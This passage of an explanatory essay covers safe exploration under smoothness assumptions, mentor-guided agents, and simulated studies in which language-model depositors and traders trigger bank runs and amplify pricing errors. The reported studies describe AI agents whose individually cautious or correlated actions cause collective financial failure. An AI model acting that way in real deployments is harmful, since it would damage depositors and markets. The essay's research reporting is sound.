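units of the present one. This is the rule that Turchetta and colleagues use, rearranged to give a radius. Each trial produces a new measurement, which clears another radius around the new setting, and the set of safe settings grows outwards.

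If L is too large, the agent only progresses more slowly. Suppose the distance actually falls by 1 cm per unit, so that the limit is 2 units away. Each step, including the first, covers a quarter of the remaining distance to the limit. After ten steps the agent is about 0.11 units from the limit and still on the safe side. An L that is too small is dangerous. If the true L is 8, the first step of half a unit could bring the drone within 8 cm of the wall.

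As with the crest of the dam, the sharp outcome does not weaken the guarantee as long as the designer sets the limit correctly. If the propellers stick out 12 cm beyond the sensor, a limit of 10 cm lets the drone crash even if every calculation was correct.

Turchetta and colleagues also require that an agent moving through the world enter a new state only if it can get there and back through safe states. Without this requirement, a rover could drive onto level ground at the bottom of a crater, where it would be safe but unable to climb out.

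### Where L comes from

The lower estimate of 12 cm is hard to obtain. SafeOpt, the algorithm that Berkenkamp and colleagues extended, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate at every point and a margin of error that widens away from the data. The proof of safety holds only if the margin is wide enough, and calculating a sufficient margin requires a measure of how irregular the unknown function is, which engineers rarely know. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a rule of thumb instead. Those implementations may work well, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they are safe.

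Fiedler and colleagues propose a version in which the Gaussian process only suggests promising settings. Safety depends on L and a bound on the measurement error. If a reading is 12.5 cm and the error is at most 0.5 cm, the lower estimate is 12 cm.

This makes L even more important. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. That is easy when geometry determines L, as with the height of a dam's crest above the water, but much harder for the strength of an embankment. A simulation of the Edenville Dam that left out liquefaction would have given a misleadingly small L. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also warns that finding an upper limit for L in practice is "not trivial".

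Recent algorithms still rely on the same assumptions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings, which takes far less computing. On maps of Martian terrain, its agent found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method and never entered an unsafe one. The designer has to supply both L and the limit, as well as a correct account of where each action leads.

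In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) allow actions to have random results, as when a rover skids on sand. Their agent counts a state as safe only if it is sure it can get back from there, whichever way it skids. They too assume a smooth safety feature with a known limit. They also assume that the agent knows how likely each skid is and can observe its own state completely.

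### Asking a mentor instead

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that has no safety feature to measure. At each step, it sees a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. It learns only from the mentor's answers and never finds out how close it came to disaster.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's own chance. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.97, the regret is 0.02. The aim is for regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. This is possible only because the agent knows T in advance and can be stricter in longer runs.

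Local generalization is the assumption that makes the mentor's answers useful elsewhere. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in situation x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

Both terms on the left concern the same situation, x, and compare the mentor's action for x with the mentor's action for x′. An ordinary Lipschitz condition would compare the same action in two different situations. Local generalization can therefore hold across a threshold. For example, if a mentor opens a dam's gates at every water level, the left-hand side is always zero, however abruptly the risk changes with the level.

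When the mentor always chooses the safest action, Lipschitz risk implies local generalization with a constant of 2L. Imagine carrying the mentor's action for x over to x′, where the mentor's own action is at least as safe, and then carrying that action back to x. Each trip can cost at most L × d(x, x′). (The main text of the paper has this implication the wrong way round, but the proof in its appendix is correct.)

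### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm combines a standard method for learning from mistakes with a check for unfamiliar situations. In the reservoir example, the mentor's possible rules might be "open the gates from 8.0 m", "open the gates from 8.1 m" and so on.

1. The agent draws up a list of candidate rules that comes close to every rule the mentor might be following, and gives each one the same weight.
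2. On a small, randomly chosen share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the rules that would have acted differently.
3. On the other steps, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that the rule recommends.
4. It then finds the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If this is too far away, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and records the answer.
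5. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

Step 4 limits the damage from a bad rule. If a rule would have the agent hold water back at 8.35 m, but the mentor has never held it back above 8.0 m, the nearest example is at least 35 cm away, so the agent asks the mentor.

For a run of a million steps with one input, the settings that Plaut and colleagues chose make the agent ask for help at random on 10% of steps and treat anything more than 0.0001 units away as unfamiliar. The agent then makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 × L to the regret, because the agent reuses actions only from very similar situations, so the total regret is at most about 0.01 × L.

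### What the theorems prove

Smooth risk alone does not guarantee safety. If the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when L is small and the agent knows it (Theorem 4.1).

The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, and the other is safe at the edges but slightly risky in the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is which, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

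With a million steps, 10,000 sections and an L of 1, the risk of the wrong action never exceeds 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks the mentor only 100 times has to guess in about 99% of sections, and half of its guesses are wrong. If it could continue after each catastrophe, it would have about 12.4 on average, so its chance of avoiding all of them is about 4 in a million. The mentor is certain to survive. The agent fails because small risks accumulate, even though the example has no threshold.

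Theorem 5.2 shows that regret approaches zero if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. It is 1 for rules of the form "open the gates at or above this level", because no such rule opens them at a low level and holds water back at a higher one. When simplicity is measured this way, the theorem also requires that situations do not cluster too tightly. Otherwise, someone who controlled the water level could keep choosing levels at which the remaining candidate rules disagree.

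Theorem E.3 shows that the guarantee fails without local generalization. The mentor takes an unusual action in one of the 10,000 sections and the usual action everywhere else. The wrong action is fatal anywhere, so the risk jumps between 0 and 1 at the edges of that section. With 100 questions, the agent has at most a 1% chance of finding the section. About 100 of the million situations will fall inside it, so the agent will almost certainly make at least one fatal mistake.

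The rule in this last example is simple, and an agent that always took the usual action would be right 99.99% of the time. That accuracy would be excellent for most learning systems, but it is useless when a single mistake is irreparable.

### The price of a steep slope

A steep slope satisfies the assumption of Theorem 5.2, but at a price. If logarithms and the other constants are ignored, the bound on regret is proportional to

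L × T^(−1/(2n+1)).

If L increases tenfold, T must grow by a factor of 10^(2n+1) to keep the same bound. With one input (n = 1), the run must be 1,000 times as long, and the agent asks roughly 316 times as many questions, although on a smaller share of steps.

In a 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who makes all the decisions from the start. Falling into a trap now counts against the agent, even if it then does as well as anyone could inside it. This makes the model more realistic, but the bound shrinks more slowly, as L × T^(−1/(2n+2)).

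| Number of inputs, n | Factor by which T must grow if L is ten times as large, original model | Same factor, 2025 extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 100 billion | 1 trillion |

In the reservoir example, the designer assumed an L of 0.01 per metre. If the risk instead rises over a single centimetre, L is about 100 per metre, or 10,000 times as large. With one input, the original bound then requires a run a trillion times as long. The bound is for the worst case, so an actual agent may do much better, but a designer who wants a proof has to use it.

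More knowledge about the mentor can make the price far lower. An appendix to the original paper treats mentors whose behaviour changes only a few times as a single input rises. For K stretches of constant behaviour, the algorithm there has a regret of at most

2 × L × K × T / g²,

where the designer chooses g and the agent asks at most g × (r + 4) questions if the inputs span a range of r.

A mentor who holds water back below some level and opens the gates above it divides the water levels into two stretches. Over a million steps and a range of 1 m, setting g to 10,000 limits the agent to 50,000 questions and its regret to 0.04 × L, with L in units per metre. If L is ten times as large, the agent can keep the same regret bound by asking about 3.2 times as many questions, without running for more steps. This result also holds when an adversary chooses the water levels. So for one input and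 a simple mentor, a steep slope mainly requires more supervision.

### A cautious mentor

A guarantee can hold even across a true jump if the mentor leaves a margin. The following example is not from Plaut and colleagues, but it follows from their definition.

Suppose holding water back always destroys a dam when the water is above some level c, and is safe otherwise. Opening the gates is safe at every level. The mentor holds water back when the level is below s, which is lower than c, and opens the gates at s or above.

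A borrowed action can do harm only if the agent is above c and copies "hold" from a level below s. In every other case, the borrowed action is as safe as the mentor's own. When harm does occur, the loss is 1 and the two levels are more than c − s apart. Local generalization therefore holds with

L = 1 / (c − s).

If c is 8.4 m and the mentor opens the gates from 8.0 m, L is 2.5 per metre. L rises to 10 if the mentor waits until 8.3 m, and to 100 if the mentor waits until 8.39 m. If the mentor switches exactly at c, no finite L works, because the agent could copy "hold" from just below 8.4 m and apply it just above.

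In this example, the risk of holding water back jumps from 0 to 1, but local generalization still holds and the mentor's action is always as safe as any other. Local generalization therefore doesn't imply Lipschitz risk, even when the mentor is optimal.

The agent can do better than the general bound here. It can't cause a catastrophe if it never copies an action from further away than c − s. In the algorithm for one input, the greatest distance from which it copies is T^(−2/3), where T is the number of steps. If distances are in metres and c − s is 1 cm, every run longer than 1,000 steps meets this condition.

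The example depends on an action that is safe on both sides of the threshold. Suppose instead that a power station takes its cooling water from the lake, and that opening the gates below 7.8 m would be catastrophic. The mentor now needs a margin on each side, and L is 1 divided by the smaller margin. The best place to switch is halfway, at 8.1 m, which gives an L of about 3.3 per metre. As the two limits approach each other, L grows without bound.

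A margin also requires the mentor, though not the agent, to know roughly where the threshold is. The agent cannot tell from the mentor's answers how wide the margin is, because a mentor who opens the gates at 8.0 m gives the same answers whether the dam fails at 8.4 m or 8.01 m.

An agent can sometimes avoid disaster even if its mentor leaves no margin. Suppose the mentor switches from holding the water back to opening the gates exactly at the threshold, and the agent knows for certain that the mentor switches only once. The agent never has to guess if it asks the mentor whenever the water is between the highest level at which the mentor has held it back and the lowest at which the mentor has opened the gates. If the levels are random and evenly spread, the agent asks fewer than 30 questions on average in a million steps, because each answer tends to narrow the gap. This strategy relies on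 knowing the shape of the mentor's rule and doesn't require smoothness. Knowing the shape is not enough for the hidden section in Theorem E.3, because answers from outside the section barely help to locate it.

The cautious mentor helps less in the 2025 extension, which requires borrowed actions to have similar effects on the next state as well as similar risks. The probabilities of the possible next states can differ by at most L times the distance. At 8.0 m, the mentor switches from holding water back, which lets the lake rise, to opening the gates, which makes it fall. The actions have these opposite effects however close together two levels on either side of 8.0 m are, so no finite L satisfies the limit. The theorem then gives no guarantee, even though both actions are safe at 8.0 m and the agent might still do well.

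There are two ways to avoid this problem. If the gauge reads only to the nearest centimetre, different readings are at least 0.01 m apart, and an L of 100 per metre is enough. The designer can also use a distance metric that puts levels on opposite sides of 8.0 m far apart. Finding the 8.0 m point is much safer than finding the crest, because it only requires asking the mentor questions.

### When nobody is there to ask

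Some agents will have to act without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives such an agent a choice between doing nothing, which always has a reward of 0, and following an existing plan, whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The plan works in familiar situations, and its average reward satisfies a Lipschitz condition with a known constant L.

The agent treats distance from the most familiar situation as a measure of danger. Beyond a distance of ln T, it always does nothing. Within that distance, it divides the situations into small cells and tries the plan in each cell until it has enough evidence that the plan does harm there.

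In a run of a million steps, the boundary is about 13.8 units away. If L is 1, the plan's average payoff inside the boundary cannot be much worse than −13.8, since it is positive at the centre. Because smoothness limits the losses in this way, the agent can experiment and tolerate a few such losses in a million steps.

A threshold inside the boundary would remove this protection. Suppose the plan works well up to a distance of 5 and loses 10 million beyond it. The agent has no evidence about the cells past 5, so it tries the plan the first time it encounters one. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that real payoffs may not be smooth and that designers may not know L. They also prove that some such caution is necessary, because if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always tries the plan at the first step can have an infinite expected loss, even when the payoff is Lipschitz.

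### Stretching the metric

Since L is a change per unit of distance, a designer can reduce it by redefining distance. Suppose the risk of holding water back rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between 8.395 m and 8.405 m, so that L is 100 per metre. If the designer counts each millimetre in that range as 10 cm, the range becomes 1 m wide and L falls to 1 per metre.

Inside the strip, the agent gains nothing, because if it tolerates an extra risk of 0.005, it can still move only 0.05 mm in real water level. It can generalise 100 times as far as before outside the strip. The designer doesn't need to know exactly where the strip is. Stretching everything from 8.3 m to 8.5 m also gives an L of 1, and the only drawback is that the agent must move in tiny steps across 20 cm instead of 1 cm.

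No amount of stretching the metric can remove a true jump. Removing it requires a gap in the metric, such as an extra 100 m between levels on opposite sides of the crest, and the gap must be exactly at the crest. If the designer puts it 1 cm too low, the jump remains. Putting a gap at every whole centimetre would work only if the crest happened to be at a whole centimetre.

An agent needs to know roughly where the danger is if risk rises steeply, and exactly where it is if risk jumps. A cautious mentor is valuable because it keeps a margin from the danger, so approximate knowledge is enough again.

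### Features that can see a threshold coming

Another approach is to describe situations by features that directly indicate danger. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* that safety often does not vary smoothly across physical space. In driving, it changes sharply when a pedestrian or another vehicle is present.

Their agent can sense every place within range before it goes there. From the places it has visited, it learns how the sensor readings relate to safety. It can then treat a clear stretch of road and one with a pedestrian on it as very different, even if they are one step apart on the map. In a simulated test, the agent never took an unsafe action.

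Wachi and colleagues still assume smoothness, but of a different kind, in which safety is a smooth, increasing function of a weighted sum of the features. This is reasonable when the sensors detect whatever makes a place dangerous. If they miss it, a safe place and a deadly one can have identical features, and no metric based on those features can distinguish them.

Plaut and colleagues' agent has a similar weakness, because it has to measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations and say that building one is still a major open problem.

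Two kinds of hidden danger are a good test for any set of features: the rate of change, which determined whether the simulated Atlantic circulation collapsed, and people's beliefs about one another, which can determine whether a bank survives.

A single sensor reading shows neither how fast something is changing nor what people believe. A lake gauge can read 8.2 m whether the water is steady or rising by 5 cm a minute. Two readings give the rate, but with an error that depends on the time between them. If each reading can be wrong by 1 cm, the rate calculated from readings one minute apart can be off by 2 cm a minute. Taking the readings ten minutes apart reduces this error to 0.2 cm a minute, but a lake rising by 5 cm a minute rises half a metre in that time. Beliefs are harder to measure than rates because sensors record what people do. A bank can count withdrawals as they happen, but the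 count becomes unusual only after a run has started.

Written descriptions can include both rates and beliefs if the writer knows them and thinks to mention them, but the distance between texts is hard to measure. "Depositors are not worried" and "Depositors are now worried" differ by one letter, and a metric that counts shared letters or words would treat them as nearly the same. The labels in the uranium batch mix-up at Mayak also differed by only one digit. A metric based on meaning would better distinguish the two sentences about depositors, but it would not help with a wrong number that looks plausible.

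The features a neural network learns depend on what it is trained to predict. A network trained to forecast the next water level is likely to represent how fast the lake is rising. A network will represent depositors' beliefs only if those beliefs leave some trace in its data, such as messages or share prices. To place the two sides of a threshold far apart, it also needs examples from both sides. For a catastrophe, the examples from beyond the threshold have to come from simulations or from accidents elsewhere.

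Even with good examples, most neural networks can only increase the distance between nearby inputs, not create a jump between them. They compute continuous functions, so if only the water level changes, two levels just below and just above the crest still get almost identical features. A network could produce a jump if one of its inputs already had one, such as the signal from a switch that closes when water touches the crest, but somebody would have to install that switch at the right height.

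## AI agents in finance and physical control

Bank runs depend on what depositors expect one another to do, and some depositors may soon be AI agents. Researchers have begun to study this by giving AI agents control of simulated deposits and investments. None of the experiments used real money or agents already working in a bank. Research on physical control includes tests on real machines, where a small difference in position can determine whether two objects touch.

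### Thirty investors in one fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank (ECB), simulated a fund with 50 investors. Twenty of them always stay. The other 30 are AI agents, and each can either take 1 today, which is called redeeming, or wait. If W agents redeem, each investor who waits receives

2 × θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash, so each redemption hurts the investors who remain.

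If no other agent redeems, waiting pays 2θ, so waiting is better than redeeming if θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 agents all redeem, waiting pays 1.31θ, so it is better only if θ is above about 0.76. Between these two values, the better choice depends on what the other agents do, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs.

Some of the agents used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of each action's payoff and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, the updated estimate after each trial was 90% of the old value plus 10% of the latest payoff. The researchers ran the 500,000-trial training 25 times. The other agents were copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that received the rules in a prompt and reasoned about them without practice.

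When waiting paid exactly the amount in the formula, the Q-learners switched together at a θ of about 0.56. The researchers then added default risk by having the fund pay its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. An investor who cares only about the average payoff should behave as before, but the Q-learners kept redeeming up to a θ of about 0.85.

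| Strength of the fund (θ) | Better choice | Q-learners, no default risk | Q-learners, default risk | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Redeem | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| 0.5 to 0.56 | Depends on the others | All redeem | All redeem | Split |
| 0.56 to 0.76 | Depends on the others | All stay | All redeem | Split |
| 0.76 to 0.85 | Stay | All stay | All redeem | All stay |
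| Above 0.85 | Stay | All stay | Mostly stay, but less reliably with longer training | All stay |

The Q-learners' mistake comes from how they learn. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone waits, so that waiting pays 1.6 on average. If an agent's estimate is exactly 1.6, five defaults in a row, which happen about once every 3,900 trials, reduce it to 0.94, less than the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The agent then starts to redeem, so it rarely finds out what waiting would have paid. It still tries random actions, but in fewer than 1% of trials by the end of training.

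Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A default hits every agent that waited, so they all become pessimistic together. Once the other 29 have left, waiting at a θ of 0.8 pays only about 1.05 on average, so an agent has little reason to come back.

The size of the loss strongly affects the switching point, which fell by about 0.2 when a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing and the average return stayed the same. Slower learning only delayed the problem. At a θ of 0.8, the agents first learned to stay and would have passed a safety test early in training, but the faster learners later drifted back to redeeming.

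Default risk had almost no effect on the language models, which compared average payoffs correctly. They had difficulty in the middle range, where they received identical prompts but reached different conclusions about what the others would do. At a θ of 0.55, some expected everyone to stay, so they stayed. Others assumed the worst, or treated both actions as equally likely, and redeemed. When Anand and colleagues removed every mention of a fund from the prompt but kept the payoffs the same, fewer agents redeemed. A risk model would therefore also need to include the prompt's wording as an input.

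Less precise information made the language models easier to predict. In one variant, each agent received its own estimate of θ, which could be wrong by up to 0.05. Global games theory then predicts that the share of agents who redeem falls linearly from 100% to zero as θ rises from about 0.52 to 0.62, so the Lipschitz constant L is 10 per unit of θ. The language models followed this prediction closely, while the Q-learners redeemed more often than predicted.

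In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary for the ECB, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suggest that private information of this kind might remedy the language models' lack of coordination. The evidence for this comes from copies of a single model playing a game that theorists have analysed for decades.

### Fifteen depositors and one bank

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) used a longer game with newer models. Fifteen depositors hold a total of 15 units in a bank for up to 12 rounds. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, and staying to the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank starts with 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which return 1.131 per unit if it keeps them but 0.85 if it sells them early.

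After W units of withdrawals, once the cash is gone, the bank's assets exceed its debts by about

1.84 − 0.217 × W.

The bank therefore fails when withdrawals pass 8.48 units, or 57% of deposits. The surplus falls smoothly, as it did in the bank with 100 depositors that could survive 26 withdrawals but not 27.

In each round, each depositor gives a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator draws the action at random. The depositors do not know how many rounds there will be, which matters because small probabilities accumulate over repeated rounds. The table shows a simplified case in which 15 equal depositors each give the same probability in every round and ignore one another.

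| Chance of withdrawing, per round | Expected share gone after 12 rounds | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 46% | 20% |
| 7% | 58% | 55% |
| 10% | 72% | 90% |

A depositor who gives a 10% chance of withdrawing probably intends to stay. If all 15 depositors give that probability for 12 rounds, the bank almost certainly fails. The risk of failure is a smooth function of the withdrawal probability, but it rises by 70 percentage points as that probability increases from 5% to 10%.

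The language models were more likely to withdraw than that. When they had no way to make agreements, their average probability of withdrawing rose towards 53%, so the failures were not just an effect of small probabilities adding up. The bank failed in 27 of 35 episodes (77%). In a second game, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower as the loans fell due, and the borrower failed in 83% of episodes.

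Fu and colleagues then let the depositors form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw, and the bank's failure rate fell to 26%. The table shows how often the bank or the borrower survived.

| Model | Bank, no agreements | Bank, coalition allowed | Borrower, no agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
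| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The averages hide large differences. DeepSeek's model never caused the bank to fail but always caused the borrower to fail, so a good result in one game did not predict a good result in the other. With only five episodes, a model that survives all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 43%, according to the paper's confidence intervals.

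The coalition worked partly because the simulator enforced it. Members could not withdraw, whatever probability of withdrawing they gave, and had to give three rounds' notice to leave. Real depositors would need a contract with the same restrictions. But the coalition also changed the behaviour of depositors who had not joined, whose average probability of withdrawing stayed near 20%. Timing also mattered. Across the bank and loan games, 82% of episodes succeeded if more than 45% of the money was committed within three rounds, compared with 37% if no more than 10% was.

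Two other kinds of agreement helped. The bank failed in 29% of episodes when it asked depositors to commit without payment, just one episode more than with the coalition, and in 46% when it offered to pay them. The promised payments counted as debts, so each one moved the bank closer to failure.

Fu and colleagues state that these percentages are not forecasts. They chose the settings so that the bank would survive if the depositors cooperated and could easily fail if they did not. The prompt also reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals might be a sign of danger. However, the result does not depend entirely on those choices. Four of the models also played with a richer bank, which by the same arithmetic could have lost about 11.5 of its 15 units and survived. That bank still failed in 17 of 20 episodes.

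### Contagion between banks

Rajan and Ruaño used a language model to stand in for human depositors, so their simulation models how panic spreads among people, not among AI agents that own deposits. Its three banks are modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, and each has 50 depositors. Some depositors have accounts at more than one bank, and they read one another's posts. A "spillover rate" sets how strongly bad news about the first bank raises fears about the second.

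One simulation study of First Republic Bank reports a tipping point near a spillover rate of 0.10. The simulated bank usually survives below that rate and usually fails above it. The claim is based on 4,900 runs, 20 for each of 245 combinations of settings.

Their detailed results fit this claim poorly. With the settings matched to Twitter data, First Republic failed in 65% of runs at a spillover rate of zero and 85% at a rate of 0.30. At a rate of 0.15, they give a range of 35% to 55% across all settings, below the 65% at zero. With only 20 runs per setting, these differences could easily be due to chance. The results do show that contagion is more likely when several channels operate together. Shared depositors alone caused failure in 20% of runs and the network of posts alone in 5%, but the two together caused it in 65%.

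The simulator also builds in a threshold by declaring First Republic failed once 35% of its deposits have gone. Replacing the language model with a simple formula gave the same tipping point. The sharp change, if it is real, therefore comes from how the researchers built the banks and the network, and it would be unsafe to attribute it to how language models reason.

### When many copies take the cautious action

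Withdrawing is the cautious choice for a single depositor. In Fu and colleagues' bank, a depositor who withdraws receives 1 for certain. Staying pays 1.114 if the bank survives, but if nine depositors withdraw and the bank fails, the six who stay receive about 0.82 each. A depositor who must choose once should therefore withdraw if it thinks the chance of failure is above about 39%.

Suppose a developer tests one such agent among 14 depositors who always stay. Even if the agent withdraws on the slightest worry, the bank will be safe, because it can pay a single depositor from its cash without selling assets. The developer concludes that the agent is careful and sells 15 copies. If the copies receive the same bad news, they all withdraw and the bank fails, even though each copy behaves just as the tested agent did.

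The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues do not rule out a bank run. Their agent aims to do as well as its mentor, so if each depositor's mentor would also have withdrawn, every agent has zero regret even though the bank fails. The risk of an action depends on how many others take it, so a designer has to evaluate the decision rule that all the copies share rather than one agent's use of it.

Different models may behave alike too. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. If these leftover parts are unrelated, they cancel out in a large market. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over N traders is

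(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²,

where σ² is the variance for one trader. More traders shrink the first term but not the second. In the experiment σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. A thousand traders would therefore still have a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.00002 if they were independent.

Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models were more strongly correlated with each other. However, the 21 pairs they compared came from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent and the statistics overstate the strength of this evidence.

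Similar behaviour among trading agents can make prices more accurate. In a simulated market where an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90, prices followed that value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. The researchers then added commentary telling every agent that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline, and agents that had always traded in the right direction now did so 42% to 68% of the time. The error grew with the share of language models in the market, so the experiment is evidence of amplification but not of a threshold.

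Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, offer a theory of how AI could move the threshold itself. In their model, a crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience. AI agents always manage to get out when they run, but humans are slower and succeed only with probability p. The system then collapses if its resilience is below

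(c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ],

where μ is the share of AI agents, c is the cost of staying and b is the payoff from staying if there is no crisis. If c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 with only humans and 0.50 with only AI agents. A system with a resilience of 0.35 is safe until AI agents make up 25% of investors. The threshold moves smoothly as AI spreads, by 0.002 for each percentage point, but a system that it passes goes from safe to unsafe.

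Danielsson and Uthemann add that more precise information would make the change from stability to crisis sharper, which agrees with the global games of Goldstein and Pauzner. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to calm markets on ordinary days but make rare crises worse. If they are right, a long period of calm would be weak evidence of safety. They also argue that a crisis could unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. Their model does not represent elapsed time, so this argument relies on the speed of trading software and on cases such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms far simpler than a language model simultaneously stopped offering to trade and share prices plunged.

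Machine-learning algorithms already account for 60% to 70% of the value of shares traded in the United States and other large markets, according to the ECB summary by Anand and colleagues. That figure does not measure whether the algorithms would all rush to exit at the same time. To assess that risk, regulators would need to know which types of AI systems investors use, and both Anand and colleagues and Danielsson and Uthemann recommend collecting this information. Danielsson and Uthemann also want central banks to prepare emergency loans that start automatically, since officials may not have time to meet.

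The public debate in 2026 has been about broader dangers. In June, Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, called for an international response to AI's potential to destabilise finance, as The Next Web (2026) reported. A week earlier, the head of the International Monetary Fund had warned that the most capable models could be used to destroy the financial system. By then the ECB had told banks to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, but a run by cautious agents involves no attacker for a bank to keep out.

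### A cup at the edge of a table

Contact is the most common source of abrupt change for a robot. A cup stays on a table if its centre of mass is over the table top and falls if it is a millimetre beyond the edge. A ball that just clears a wall lands on the far side, and one that flies slightly lower bounces back. In both examples, almost identical movements by the robot can lead to different outcomes.

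Contact has this effect because two objects push on each other only when they touch. Once they do, the force can rise from zero to an object's full weight almost immediately. Real surfaces give a little, so the force rises steeply but continuously. If a hard surface sinks by a thousandth of a millimetre under a force of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, the Lipschitz constant L is 10 million newtons per metre.

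Thresholds cause trouble for robots that learn from gradients. A gradient is the slope of the payoff as a setting changes, and the robot improves by moving each setting uphill. Suppose a robot places a cup on a table and earns 1 if the cup stays up and 0 if it falls. The payoff is flat on both sides of the table's edge, so the slope is zero everywhere except exactly at the edge, where it is undefined. The robot therefore receives no signal to move the cup inwards.

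Random error in the robot's arm makes the average payoff change smoothly with where it aims. If it aims 0.5 cm inside the edge and its error has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the cup stays up 69% of the time. Aiming 1 mm further in raises this by about 3.5 percentage points. But a robot that calculates the payoff's slope within each trial and averages the results still gets zero, so it has to compare outcomes across trials to estimate the slope of the average.

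Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues analysed this problem in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022). Differentiable simulators calculate exact slopes, which many researchers hoped would make learning faster. They showed that these slopes can be systematically wrong when there are jumps, and very erratic when contact is stiff. Suppose a simulator replaces the edge of the table with a ramp 0.01 mm wide. Only about one trial in 2,800 lands on the ramp, where the slope is enormous. After 1,000 trials, there is a 70% chance that every slope has been zero. They proposed a weighted average of the exact slopes and estimates made by comparing trials.

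Later work uses the smoothing deliberately. In 2023 Pang, Suh and colleagues showed that, for simple systems, averaging over random trials has the same effect as softening the contact in the simulator, so that objects begin to push on each other just before they touch. Planning with softened contact gave results comparable to those of trial-and-error learning and took far less computing.

Smoothing helps a robot learn, but each attempt still either leaves the cup upright or fails to, even when the average reward is 0.69. In a laboratory, someone can replace the cup and the robot can try again. An agent that controls something irreplaceable can use the same method only in a simulator, so its safety depends on whether the simulator places the threshold correctly.

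### Plasmas, reservoirs and power grids

Fusion experiments have tested learned control near a real threshold. A tokamak holds hot gas, or plasma, in a magnetic field. Higher pressure produces more fusion but makes the field more likely to tear, which can end the experiment abruptly. In 2024 Seo and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained a controller to keep the predicted risk of tearing below a chosen level and tested it on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The system predicted the risk up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which gave the controller time to adjust the heating and shape of the plasma.

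The plasma could have torn, which made the test realistic in one important way. But a handful of successful runs cannot establish a low failure rate. Losing control also has different consequences than in a fission plant, because the plasma cools and the reaction stops. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how a learned controller would handle a chain reaction.

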